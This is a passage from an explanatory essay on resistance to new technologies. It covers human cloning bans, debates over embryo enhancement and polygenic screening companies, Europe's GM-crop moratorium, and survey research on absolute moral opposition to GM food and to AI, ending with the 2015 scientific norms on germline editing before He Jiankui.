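Governments responded within days. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, asked private laboratories to hold off, and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report. Its members disagreed about the deeper moral questions but agreed that cloning a child would be unsafe. For that reason, they recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

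The public was much more hostile to human cloning than it had been to IVF. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,005 American adults just after the announcement, 89% called human cloning morally unacceptable and 74% said it was against God's will. About a third said they would join a demonstration against cloning, and only 7% said they would clone themselves if they had the chance.

Many countries then banned human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. Several states have their own laws.

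France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, or cloning to produce a child. Almost every government agreed on that aim. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never start a pregnancy. Britain and other countries that allowed this research refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

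Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed to have produced one but offered no evidence. Large majorities of Americans have continued to tell Gallup that cloning humans is morally wrong.

There are three main explanations for why this opposition lasted:

- **Safety.** Most cloned animal embryos die, and some of the animals that are born have serious defects. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but they also lost most of their embryos. The technique has never had its Louise Brown, though this is partly because of the bans. IVF's opponents had no law in place when she was born.
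- **Moral objection.** People worried about treating a child as a copy, and about the burden of growing up as somebody's genetic twin. But they had also objected to IVF on moral grounds, and most of them had come to accept it or had stopped fighting it.
- **Weak demand.** Infertile couples can usually use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Compare the 7% who would clone themselves with the 53% who would have used IVF. The questions differ, but the gap is very large.

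Research cloning helps to separate these explanations because it uses the same laboratory technique as cloning babies, and people who believe that embryos have full moral status have at least as much reason to oppose it. But patients' groups and scientists wanted the stem cells and lobbied hard for research cloning, while nobody with comparable influence defended cloning babies. The patients' groups and scientists helped to stop the American bill, and their governments divided the United Nations.

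Moral objection therefore explains well how quickly governments acted, and safety gave people who disagreed about ethics a reason they could share. Weak demand seems to better explain why the bans have lasted. If cloning had been the only way for millions of couples to have a child, the laws would probably have been challenged at some point in the past quarter of a century.

### The arguments over enhancement

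Dolly also revived a philosophical argument about whether people should design their children at all. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), Kass, who had by then softened his view of IVF for married couples, argued that disgust is sometimes "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that people cannot fully put into words. Few people can give a complete argument against incest between consenting adults, for example, but most would trust their revulsion.

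Kass admitted that people have calmly accepted some things that once disgusted them. This is a serious problem for his argument, because he offers no good way to tell wise disgust from prejudice. In Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* (2025), the bioethicist James Hughes pointed out that people once found interracial marriage and IVF unnatural too. The British philosopher John Harris called reasoning from disgust "olfactory moral philosophy". Disgust may be a good reason to look for an argument, but it can't replace one. Kass's essay has held up better as a prediction of how people will react to a new technology than as a moral argument.

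Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, tried to supply the missing argument in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He thinks that parents should appreciate children as gifts, and that designing them expresses a desire for mastery that damages the relationship between parent and child. He also thinks that successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share with the less fortunate, and he predicts that this reason would weaken if parents chose and paid for their children's talents.

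Sandel allows medical treatment because it restores a child's health without trying to perfect the child. He also criticises parents who push their children relentlessly through tutoring and sport, so pointing out that parents already do this doesn't answer him. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, gives a better reply in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argues that parents can want to improve some things about a child and still accept what they cannot control, and that whether enhancement makes people less humble or generous is a question for evidence. Sandel describes a bad attitude convincingly, but he gives much less reason to think that everyone who uses the technology will have that attitude, or that the law should forbid the technology.

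The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the child. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that people whose parents had designed their genes might be unable to see themselves as sole authors of their own lives, because they couldn't argue with a genetic programme and reject it as a teenager can with her upbringing. He would allow edits to prevent serious disease, because one can safely assume the child would agree.

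Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes. Habermas knew this, but he argued that being subject to another person's plan differs from being subject to chance. How much this matters depends on the trait. Arthur Caplan, another of Gizmodo's bioethicists, thinks parents would wrong a child by designing them to be a tennis player, because that would narrow the child's choices. He sees no such problem with a stronger immune system, which is useful in almost any life.

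Habermas's argument is weaker against embryo selection. If parents had chosen a different embryo, they would have had a different child, so selection did not deprive the child they had of a life without interference. That child may still feel pressure to meet their expectations. In NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), University of Utah bioethicist James Tabery imagined parents saying "We paid for you to be smart" to a child who was struggling at school.

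The argument from inequality is that if enhancement works and only rich families can afford it, their children will gain another advantage. This argument does not depend on any view of human nature. Buchanan replies that useful technologies often become cheap and that governments can subsidise them. He adds that everybody may benefit from living among healthier or more capable people. That is true of immunity to infection, but not of height, where much of the advantage lies in being taller than others. Caplan thinks the objection is fair but politically weak, because unequal access has never stopped a technology that the rich and the middle class wanted.

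Other critics compare enhancement to eugenics. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials considered unfit, and Nazi Germany sterilised and killed many more. Hughes responds that this history is a reason to keep the state out of reproduction and leave the choice to parents. That addresses coercion, but not the objection to ranking possible children by genetic worth, whoever does it. Many disabled people find such ranking insulting, and millions of free choices could produce a result nobody had voted for.

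Supporters of enhancement also make a positive case. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) that couples should select the child who can expect the best life, and should consider traits such as intelligence as well as disease. The weak point in his argument is the word "best", since people disagree about what makes a life go well and genes predict it badly. Harris went further in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) and denied that the line between treatment and enhancement matters morally. Vaccines, for example, enhance healthy people by giving them a protection they did not have. Buchanan is more cautious and thinks that each enhancement needs its own assessment, and that neither a general ban nor a general duty makes sense.

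### Treating disease and raising intelligence in the polls

Most of the public draws the line that Harris rejects. In spring 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 US adults about changing a baby's genetic characteristics for three purposes. For each purpose, respondents could say that the change was an appropriate use of medical technology or that it took the technology too far. In 2019 and 2020, Pew asked similar questions in 20 countries and territories, with "misuse" as the alternative to appropriate use.

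| Purpose of the change | Appropriate: United States, 2018 | Appropriate: median of 20 places, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 72% | 70% |
| Reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life | 60% | 60% |
| Make the baby more intelligent | 19% | 14% |

India was an exception, with 64% accepting genetic changes to increase intelligence. Support for treatment was also less solid than it looked. When Pew asked Americans about testing gene editing on human embryos, which developing such treatments would probably require, 65% said this would go too far.

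In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 Americans about widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. Thirty percent called it a good idea for society, 30% called it a bad idea and 39% were unsure. About half (48%) would want it for their own baby.

Selecting embryos bothers people less than editing them. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Public Views on Polygenic Screening of Embryos*, asked more than 6,000 Americans to imagine free, safe services that would slightly raise a child's chance of attending a top university. About 38% were more likely than not to use embryo screening for this, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for a course to prepare for the entrance test. As in the study that Dolan reported, concrete questions drew more interest than general ones. At least a substantial minority is interested in a service that most people condemn when a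 pollster asks about "making a baby more intelligent".

### Embryo selection on sale

Several American companies now sell this service. Orchid calculates only health risks. Herasight also estimates height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. Nucleus was charging $8,999 for up to 20 embryos in December 2025, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* (2025). Prices elsewhere reach $50,000, excluding IVF.

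According to NPR, the companies said that by May 2026 they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and helped create dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. The customers NPR interviewed mostly talked about illness. Christian Ward, who has type 1 diabetes, didn't want to pass it on. Max Reilly was mainly worried about Alzheimer's disease but also wanted the smartest children possible.

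The companies use polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. A variant that affects height, for example, typically adds 0.1 to 1 millimetre, Porneso explains. The parents see their embryos ranked by score. Porneso thinks they need at least five embryos for this to be worthwhile, and ideally ten or more, which many infertile couples can't produce.

On average, such scores explain about 10% of the differences between people. They explain less of the difference between siblings, which is the comparison that matters when parents choose among their embryos. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine, says the best score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans, about 5% among siblings and almost none among people of colour. Researchers built most of these scores from the DNA of people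 with European ancestry.

Suppose siblings' IQs vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 11 points. If a score explained 5% of this variation, its predictions would have a standard deviation of 11 × √0.05, or about 2.5 points. The highest of ten random draws is usually about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so choosing the top-scoring embryo of ten would gain roughly 4 points over choosing at random. With five embryos, the gain would be about 3 points. Individual children would still differ from their predictions by much more than this. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from ten embryos.

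The companies claim larger gains. Herasight said selection with its predictor could add 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a sympathetic account. A 9-point gain from choosing among ten embryos would require a score that explained more than a quarter of the variation in IQ among siblings. In November 2026 Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus's model projected a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, parents who chose the top embryo could expect to gain about half that much compared with choosing at random.

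Disease prediction is more promising. Porneso estimates that using a powerful score for type 2 diabetes could reduce the risk by as much as 15%. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, worries that parents who select for one trait may unknowingly select for a disease.

Nucleus advertised embryo selection across the New York subway in November 2025, with slogans such as "Have your best baby" and "IQ is 50% genetic". TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) counted more than 1,000 advertisements in subway cars, although the company could not offer the service in New York State. A writer in the student newspaper Washington Square News (2025) called the campaign "a modern version of eugenics". Fast Company compared it with one for Friend, an AI companion, whose posters New Yorkers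 had vandalised that autumn. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, replied that "best" meant reducing the risk of disease.

The critics came from groups that rarely agree. Ball (*There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, 2026) attacked parents picking the most genetically acceptable embryo. Waters, Graham and colleagues, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation (*The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, 2025), argued much as Sandel had that screening erodes unconditional love, and urged Congress to act. Fechtel (*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, 2026) objected that companies like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

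Doctors' organisations concentrated on the evidence for polygenic embryo screening. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that the practice had "moved too fast with too little evidence". The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), went further and rejected selection for non-medical traits altogether.

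Embryo-screening companies answer that people condemned IVF at first too, and they share some of its advantages, including private funding, paying customers and parents with sympathetic reasons. But Louise Brown's birth proved that IVF could work, whereas a healthy baby born after screening would probably have been healthy anyway. Nobody can check an IQ prediction until the child is older, and even then, showing that the scores had helped would require comparing many children. The companies can therefore grow for years without proving their critics wrong or producing an obvious failure.

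So far the criticism has led to little regulation. American law doesn't limit which traits parents may select for, and in March 2025 a federal court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate laboratories' in-house tests. The clearest setback for Nucleus came in September 2026, when the advertising industry's own watchdog found that the company had overstated its accuracy in predicting disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). The watchdog can only recommend changes, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

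Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that its fertility regulator has approved, which rules out ranking them by IQ. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some couples had got around this rule by using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data from their clinics and sending it to Herasight in the United States.

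## Genetically modified food and the measurement of moral opposition, including to AI

Parents who pay to screen their embryos expect to benefit, but few European shoppers expected to benefit from genetically modified (GM) food when it arrived in 1996. The first major GM crops were soybeans that survived a weedkiller and maize that produced its own insecticide. These helped farmers and the companies that sold the seed, but the food looked and tasted the same and cost about as much.

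Within three years Europe had largely shut the technology out. Psychologists later found that most opponents of GM food said no benefit, however great, would justify it. Some of those psychologists have since asked people similar questions about AI.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Opponents organised before most people had heard of the technology. The West German Greens and British environmental groups questioned its safety in the 1980s, and Germany passed a law on genetic engineering in 1990. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) describes the law's safety requirements as almost prohibitively high.

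At first British shoppers didn't seem to mind GM food. In February 1996 two supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well.

Three events over the next year changed the mood. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. Later that year the first GM soybeans arrived from the United States. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers couldn't avoid them. Then, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM crops, but BSE had discredited the kind of official who was now calling GM food safe.

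In 1997, Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the European Union had just approved. The supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and most large British chains had done the same by the spring of 1999. Sainsbury's and Safeway stopped selling their GM tomato purée.

New GM crops needed the support of a large majority of EU governments, weighted by population. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Together they had enough votes to do it. No law imposed this halt, but the EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

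The five governments had set conditions, and approvals resumed after the EU met them with new rules, so the pause was a moratorium by the definition used here. Opposition continued after it ended. Farmers in the EU grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, nearly all of it one type of maize, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation without giving evidence of a safety risk, and more than half of them soon did.

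Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court nonetheless ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the same strict rules as older GM crops. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, a 2022 review, found that consumer opposition was still strong in Europe and that European caution extended to gene-edited crops.

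In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to relax the law. Gene-edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most of the GM rules, though their seed would still need a label. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides, the two traits of the first GM crops, would not qualify. The deal then went to both institutions for formal approval.

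### Why the United States went the other way

American regulators decided in 1992 to judge a GM food by what was in it rather than how it was made. Farmers adopted the seeds quickly, and by 2000 GM varieties covered more than half of the country's soybean fields. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* cites an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the foods Americans eat contain some GM ingredients.

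The United States had its own trigger event in 2000, when environmental groups found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but no wider restrictions followed. Unlike BSE and Dolly, this incident involved GM food, so how directly a trigger event relates to GM food doesn't seem to determine how much effect it has. By then American farmers had a large stake in the crops, and no group of states could block federal approvals as five governments had done in Europe.

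American companies could still drop a crop if they feared their customers' reaction. In 2001 Monsanto, the largest developer of GM seeds, stopped selling an insect-resistant potato after McDonald's and other big buyers turned it down.

### Harrison's lessons for AI protesters

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, studied the European campaign against GM crops to see whether protesters could bring about a pause in American AI development. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. Harrison based the lessons for AI on about ten more hours of reading and was less confident in them.

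One encouraging lesson for protesters was that public opposition can grow without mass demonstrations. Harrison cites surveys in which opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, 51% to 81% in Greece and 33% to 51% in Britain. Yet Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration in those years with tens of thousands of people. Small groups attracted the press with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes.

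Harrison mainly advised AI protesters to talk about injustice more than risk. Anti-GM campaigners had a villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan", while AI protesters had slogans about the probability of extinction and tended to blame an arms race that nobody in particular had started. Harrison thought AI protesters would mobilise more people by attacking executives who warned that AI could kill everyone but built it anyway, or by asking why a few companies should make such a decision for all of humanity.

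This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from general research on social movements. The European campaigners also warned constantly about toxins, allergies and damage to wildlife, so we can't tell from their success which message worked. Arguments about injustice and risk are also hard to separate, because part of the injustice was that companies were exposing shoppers to a risk, real or not, without offering them any benefit.

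Opponents of genetically modified food had political allies in Europe. By the end of 1998, Green parties had joined the governments of Germany, France and Italy, and ministers could respond to protests with votes in Brussels. Harrison found no party in power that wanted to pause AI, and considered this the biggest obstacle, outweighing all the reasons for optimism.

Harrison also doubted that the supermarket campaigns would work against AI. A shopper can buy another brand of soup, and a supermarket loses little by changing its supplier. But AI is part of many different products, and people can use much of it for free. AI companies also cared less about short-term profits than food companies did.

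### Measuring opposition that evidence can't change

The European dispute did not show how many opponents would have accepted GM food if convinced that it was safe and useful. In the summer of 2013, the psychologists Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed Americans on this question, using a sample that matched the population in age, sex and income. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016) analyses the answers of 859 people who passed two attention checks.

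The respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. Those who disagreed with "I do not oppose this" and agreed that such engineering should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" counted as absolute opponents. This is the standard measure of opposition that is insensitive to consequences.

The other two statements tested related features of moral belief. Someone who is *quantity-insensitive* thinks doing a little of something is as wrong as doing twice as much. A *universalist* thinks an act is wrong even in a country where everyone accepts it.

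The researchers excluded 56 people who had contradicted themselves. Of the remaining 803, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those who opposed it did so absolutely. These absolute opponents made up 46% of everyone in the analysis.

The same team later surveyed 1,599 people in three countries and found that most opponents in each country were consequence-insensitive (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*). The table combines this result with figures from the team's 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*. The two sets of figures match so closely that they probably come from the same surveys, in which case the answers date from 2019 or earlier.

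| | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed | Absolute share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

In *Revisiting GMOs*, a survey of 3,002 people in five European countries, only 31% of French respondents said they would refuse GM food, while 23% would eat it and 46% said they didn't have enough information to decide. Across all five countries, only 17% would refuse. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that 85% of French adults truly believe no benefit could justify genetic engineering, since hardly anyone who believed that should be willing to eat GM food.

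The questions explain much of this gap. The absolutism survey had no "don't know" option and covered animals as well as plants, and many people who accept a modified soybean might object to a modified pig. Scott and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 54% of Americans said they knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about biotechnology. When people who know little about a subject have to agree or disagree with a strongly worded statement, some probably use their answer to express unease.

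In the same American survey, 72% of respondents were absolutely opposed to fishing methods that kill dolphins, which supports this suspicion. Some no doubt hold that as an inviolable principle, but others may have chosen "no matter how great the benefits" just because it was the strongest available way to say they dislike it.

### Disgust, fear and perceived risk

The team thought much of the absolute opposition came from disgust. They described people eating GM food, such as tomatoes with genes added to keep them fresh, and asked respondents how disgusted they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted in general.

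Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, suspected that people were using the word "disgusted" loosely. They ran a new experiment with 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania, though it is sometimes mistaken for a reanalysis of the earlier data. In two sessions three weeks apart, the students rated unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a sweaty hand. In one session they rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other they rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they answered a seemingly unrelated survey on political attitudes that included a measure of absolute opposition to GM food.

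The general "disgusting" ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with opposition to GM food, about what the earlier study would suggest. Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which is what psychologists usually mean by disgust, had almost no correlation with opposition (0.03). Feeling creeped out had a correlation of 0.25. When the researchers asked some of the students what "creeped out" meant to them, most associated it with unease about a possible threat. Royzman and colleagues concluded that fear of something strange and uncertain lies behind absolute opposition, and that explaining how genetic engineering works might help more than advertising its benefits.

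A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people, and the sample was small and young. But the original American data from Scott and colleagues also point towards fear. Although nearly half of that sample said that risks were irrelevant, perceived risk was the best predictor of whether people wanted legal restrictions on GM food, and was more than four times as strong a predictor as disgust. Perceived benefits made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

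### The same questions about AI

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who trained at the University of Toronto, led a similar project on AI, with Yoel Inbar, who worked on the GM food surveys, as a co-author. The project's working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2025 and later extended, reports four studies.

In the first, they measured moral language in nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as headlines about GM organisms and vaccines. Another version of the paper reports surges in moral language after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Headlines show how journalists and the people they quote talk about AI, which may differ from what the public thinks. Harrison noted, the year after ChatGPT's launch, that it had not led to street protests.

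The second and third studies surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed AI outright, depending on the use, compared with the 64% who opposed genetic engineering in 2013. Most opponents of a given use said their view would hold whatever the risks and benefits, and they also tended to be quantity-insensitive and universalist. In an early version of the paper, this was true of most opponents for only three of the four uses (art, companions and legal AI).

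"Most opponents" can therefore be a very small group. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, stressed in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud they are. The comparison with GM food isn't exact because the GM food survey asked about the whole technology, while the AI survey asked about particular uses.

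The researchers then compared the answers across uses and found that a statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted them best. People who objected morally to one use of AI tended to object to the others, though they usually gave practical reasons. If people had judged each use on its own risks and benefits, someone's view of AI art should have revealed little about their view of legal AI.

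The researchers take this to mean that people have a general moral reaction to AI and find the reasons afterwards. That is a good explanation, but distrust of the companies that make all these products could produce the same pattern. The attitude may also not be specific to AI. In the study by Royzman and colleagues, students who were absolutely opposed to GM food also tended to be absolutely opposed to nuclear power and stem cell research, and those answers formed a single factor too.

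In the fourth study, the team invited participants back 75 or 573 days after the surveys and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralised AI more were less likely to use it, with AI use falling by 42% for each standard deviation increase in moralisation score.

### Which uses of AI people reject

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examined why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. Each of 589 Americans rated 12 uses from a list of 100 on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it politely.

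The participants also marked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The researchers then predicted each use's average rating from the pattern in the other 99. The five qualities together accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than the balance of the two.

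Some of this success may be circular, because people who already dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To check, the researchers averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it. This cut the figure to 46.6%, which is still high for five tick boxes.

Of these qualities, benefit mattered most for personal uses. The model predicted that a use everyone considered beneficial would score 2.7 points higher than an otherwise identical use that nobody considered beneficial. For uses by organisations, benefit had no clear effect, while unnaturalness and dishonesty each lowered the predicted score by more than two points. Perceived benefits had also made no clear difference to support for restricting GM food. People may be more willing to make trade-offs when they will receive the benefit themselves.

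This study is compatible with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found, because they concern different things. Some people object to AI more than others do, across all its uses, and nearly everybody finds some uses worse than others. A forecast of resistance to a new AI product would need both facts.

Eriksson and colleagues also found that participants, on average, considered it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to continue existing (5.24 out of 7). Few Americans seem to believe that AI has the kind of moral standing that has sustained the disputes over fetal and embryo research, so one major source of absolute opposition is missing for now.

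People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it. This could mean that familiarity reduces opposition, as companies hope, or that people who object to AI avoid it. The grading task suggests that avoidance explains at least part of the association.

### Do people who say "never" mean it?

In a pilot study with 355 online workers, Scott and colleagues tested whether arguments for GM food would reduce absolute opposition to it. They showed some participants ten arguments, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before asking about absolute opposition. Of those who saw the arguments first, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. The researchers concluded that the arguments didn't reliably shift opposition, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a real drop of ten points.

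The 2019 talk reported that 31% of absolute opponents, who had just said that no benefit could be great enough, changed their minds after reading a moral counterargument. Arguments about safety, naturalness or playing God changed the minds of 9% to 18%. Nobody knows whether the changes would have lasted a month, but a commitment that nearly a third of people drop after reading one argument is not absolute in any ordinary sense. The result also suggests that such opponents respond to reasons if those reasons address what bothers them.

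Asking people to think harder changes their judgments less. In a survey described in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants judged uses of AI, listed the harms and benefits of developing and not developing them, and then judged the uses again. Their answers hardly changed. This is consistent with people reasoning backwards from a moral reaction, but it would also happen if they had considered the obvious points the first time.

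Behavior is a better test of moral opposition than survey answers. GM opponents in the United States must often eat GM ingredients, as Scott and colleagues point out, though many don't know it. The AI grading task is the best evidence that survey answers predict behavior, because participants gave up a benefit and because the researchers had measured their attitudes up to a year and a half before. But the 42% figure is an average decline in use, so we can't tell from it how many people refused altogether. Isolating the effect of moral conviction would require comparing absolute opponents with people who dislike AI just as much but would accept a trade-off. The stakes were also small compared with those for an employee whose manager expects everyone to use AI.

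Refusing to use a product is different from trying to stop others from using it, and the evidence on the latter comes mainly from what people say they would do. Inbar and colleagues found that people who opposed GM food regardless of its consequences were more willing than other opponents to take part in activism. In a German survey of 636 people, Jauernig and colleagues found that opponents were more willing to donate money to keep GM food out than supporters were to bring it in. This imbalance could give a committed minority more political influence than its size alone would.

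But the number of absolute opponents is a weak predictor of what governments will do. In the three-country survey, 53% of Americans were absolutely opposed to genetic engineering, yet most processed food in the United States contains its products. The much lower figures for AI therefore don't by themselves imply that restrictions are coming. Europe had more opponents, but it also had campaigners who were already organised, supermarkets that could switch suppliers cheaply, and five governments with enough votes to stop approvals.

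### Is it wrong to refuse the trade-off?

Many researchers in this field treat opposition that is insensitive to consequences as a problem to solve. Scott and colleagues think it "bodes poorly for public discourse", because people who won't consider any trade-offs have little to discuss with policymakers, who have to make them. Jauernig and colleagues partly blame it for the failure of the German debate.

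Golden Rice illustrates their case well. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, and scientists engineered the rice to supply the vitamin. Greenpeace campaigned against it for years, and in 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on the group to stop. Well-fed opponents in Europe suffer none of the harm if they are wrong about this crop. Absolute opponents have also decided in advance that evidence doesn't count, so they have no way of discovering a mistake.

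However, almost everyone refuses some trade-offs, and refusing need not be a failure of reasoning, as when a parent won't name a price for a child. Most people would not want a court to convict an innocent person even if doing so calmed a riot, and Scott and colleagues mention that many would ban the sale of human organs even if such sales made people better off on average. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in agriculture, discusses "taboo trade-offs", in which people find the very idea of choosing offensive.

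The survey item may also misclassify some people who do care about consequences. Respondents must accept that the benefits are great and the risks minor, and after BSE a European shopper might reasonably distrust whoever offered that assurance. Others have concerns that benefits such as better yields don't address, including who owns the seed. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, a 2015 review, lists worries about patents, small farmers and global inequality.

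Jauernig and colleagues explain that most moral theories that reject pure cost-benefit reasoning still give consequences some weight, and only absolutism gives them none. Someone between pure cost-benefit reasoning and absolutism might think that people have a strong right to know what they are eating, but that preventing a famine would override it. Respondents can't express this view by agreeing or disagreeing with a single survey item.

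A refusal seems easier to defend when the objection is to the act itself. A defendant may have a right to a human judge, for example, and a more accurate machine wouldn't remove that right. Refusing a whole technology is much harder to defend, because a translation tool and an autonomous weapon have little in common apart from how engineers build them.

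## The He Jiankui affair: how a scientific norm was broken and what followed

Campaigners and shoppers led the resistance to GM food. When CRISPR made it practical to edit human embryos, scientists were the first to call for restraint, as they had been with recombinant DNA. By the end of 2015, many of the field's leaders had agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. He Jiankui (He is the family name), a young biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, did so anyway. About sixty people outside his team knew or suspected what he was doing, and none of them made it public.

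### What scientists agreed in 2015

In early 2015, rumours spread that researchers had already edited human embryos in the laboratory. In March, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors published a comment in *Nature* asking scientists to stop all such work, even if no pregnancy would follow. Lanphier ran Sangamo BioSciences, a Californian company developing treatments that edit patients' body cells. The group feared that attempts to create designer babies would turn the public against all gene editing, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu called this reasoning "seriously flawed" in *Germ-line editing*. Many technologies, including IVF, had unpredictable effects on future generations when they were new.

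A week later, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) proposed a different limit in *A Prudent Path Forward*. They wanted to discourage any attempt to create an edited child, even in countries whose laws might allow it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications. But they encouraged laboratory research into whether CRISPR was accurate and effective enough for this purpose.

In December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee, which Baltimore chaired, published its conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). The committee supported laboratory research on embryos but considered any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". A footnote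 specified that "clinical use" included research trials, so the conditions also applied to experimental pregnancies.

Lanphier's rule would have been the simplest to apply, because editing any human embryo would have broken it, but it never became the norm. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies, and eight months later the summit committee endorsed research of this kind.

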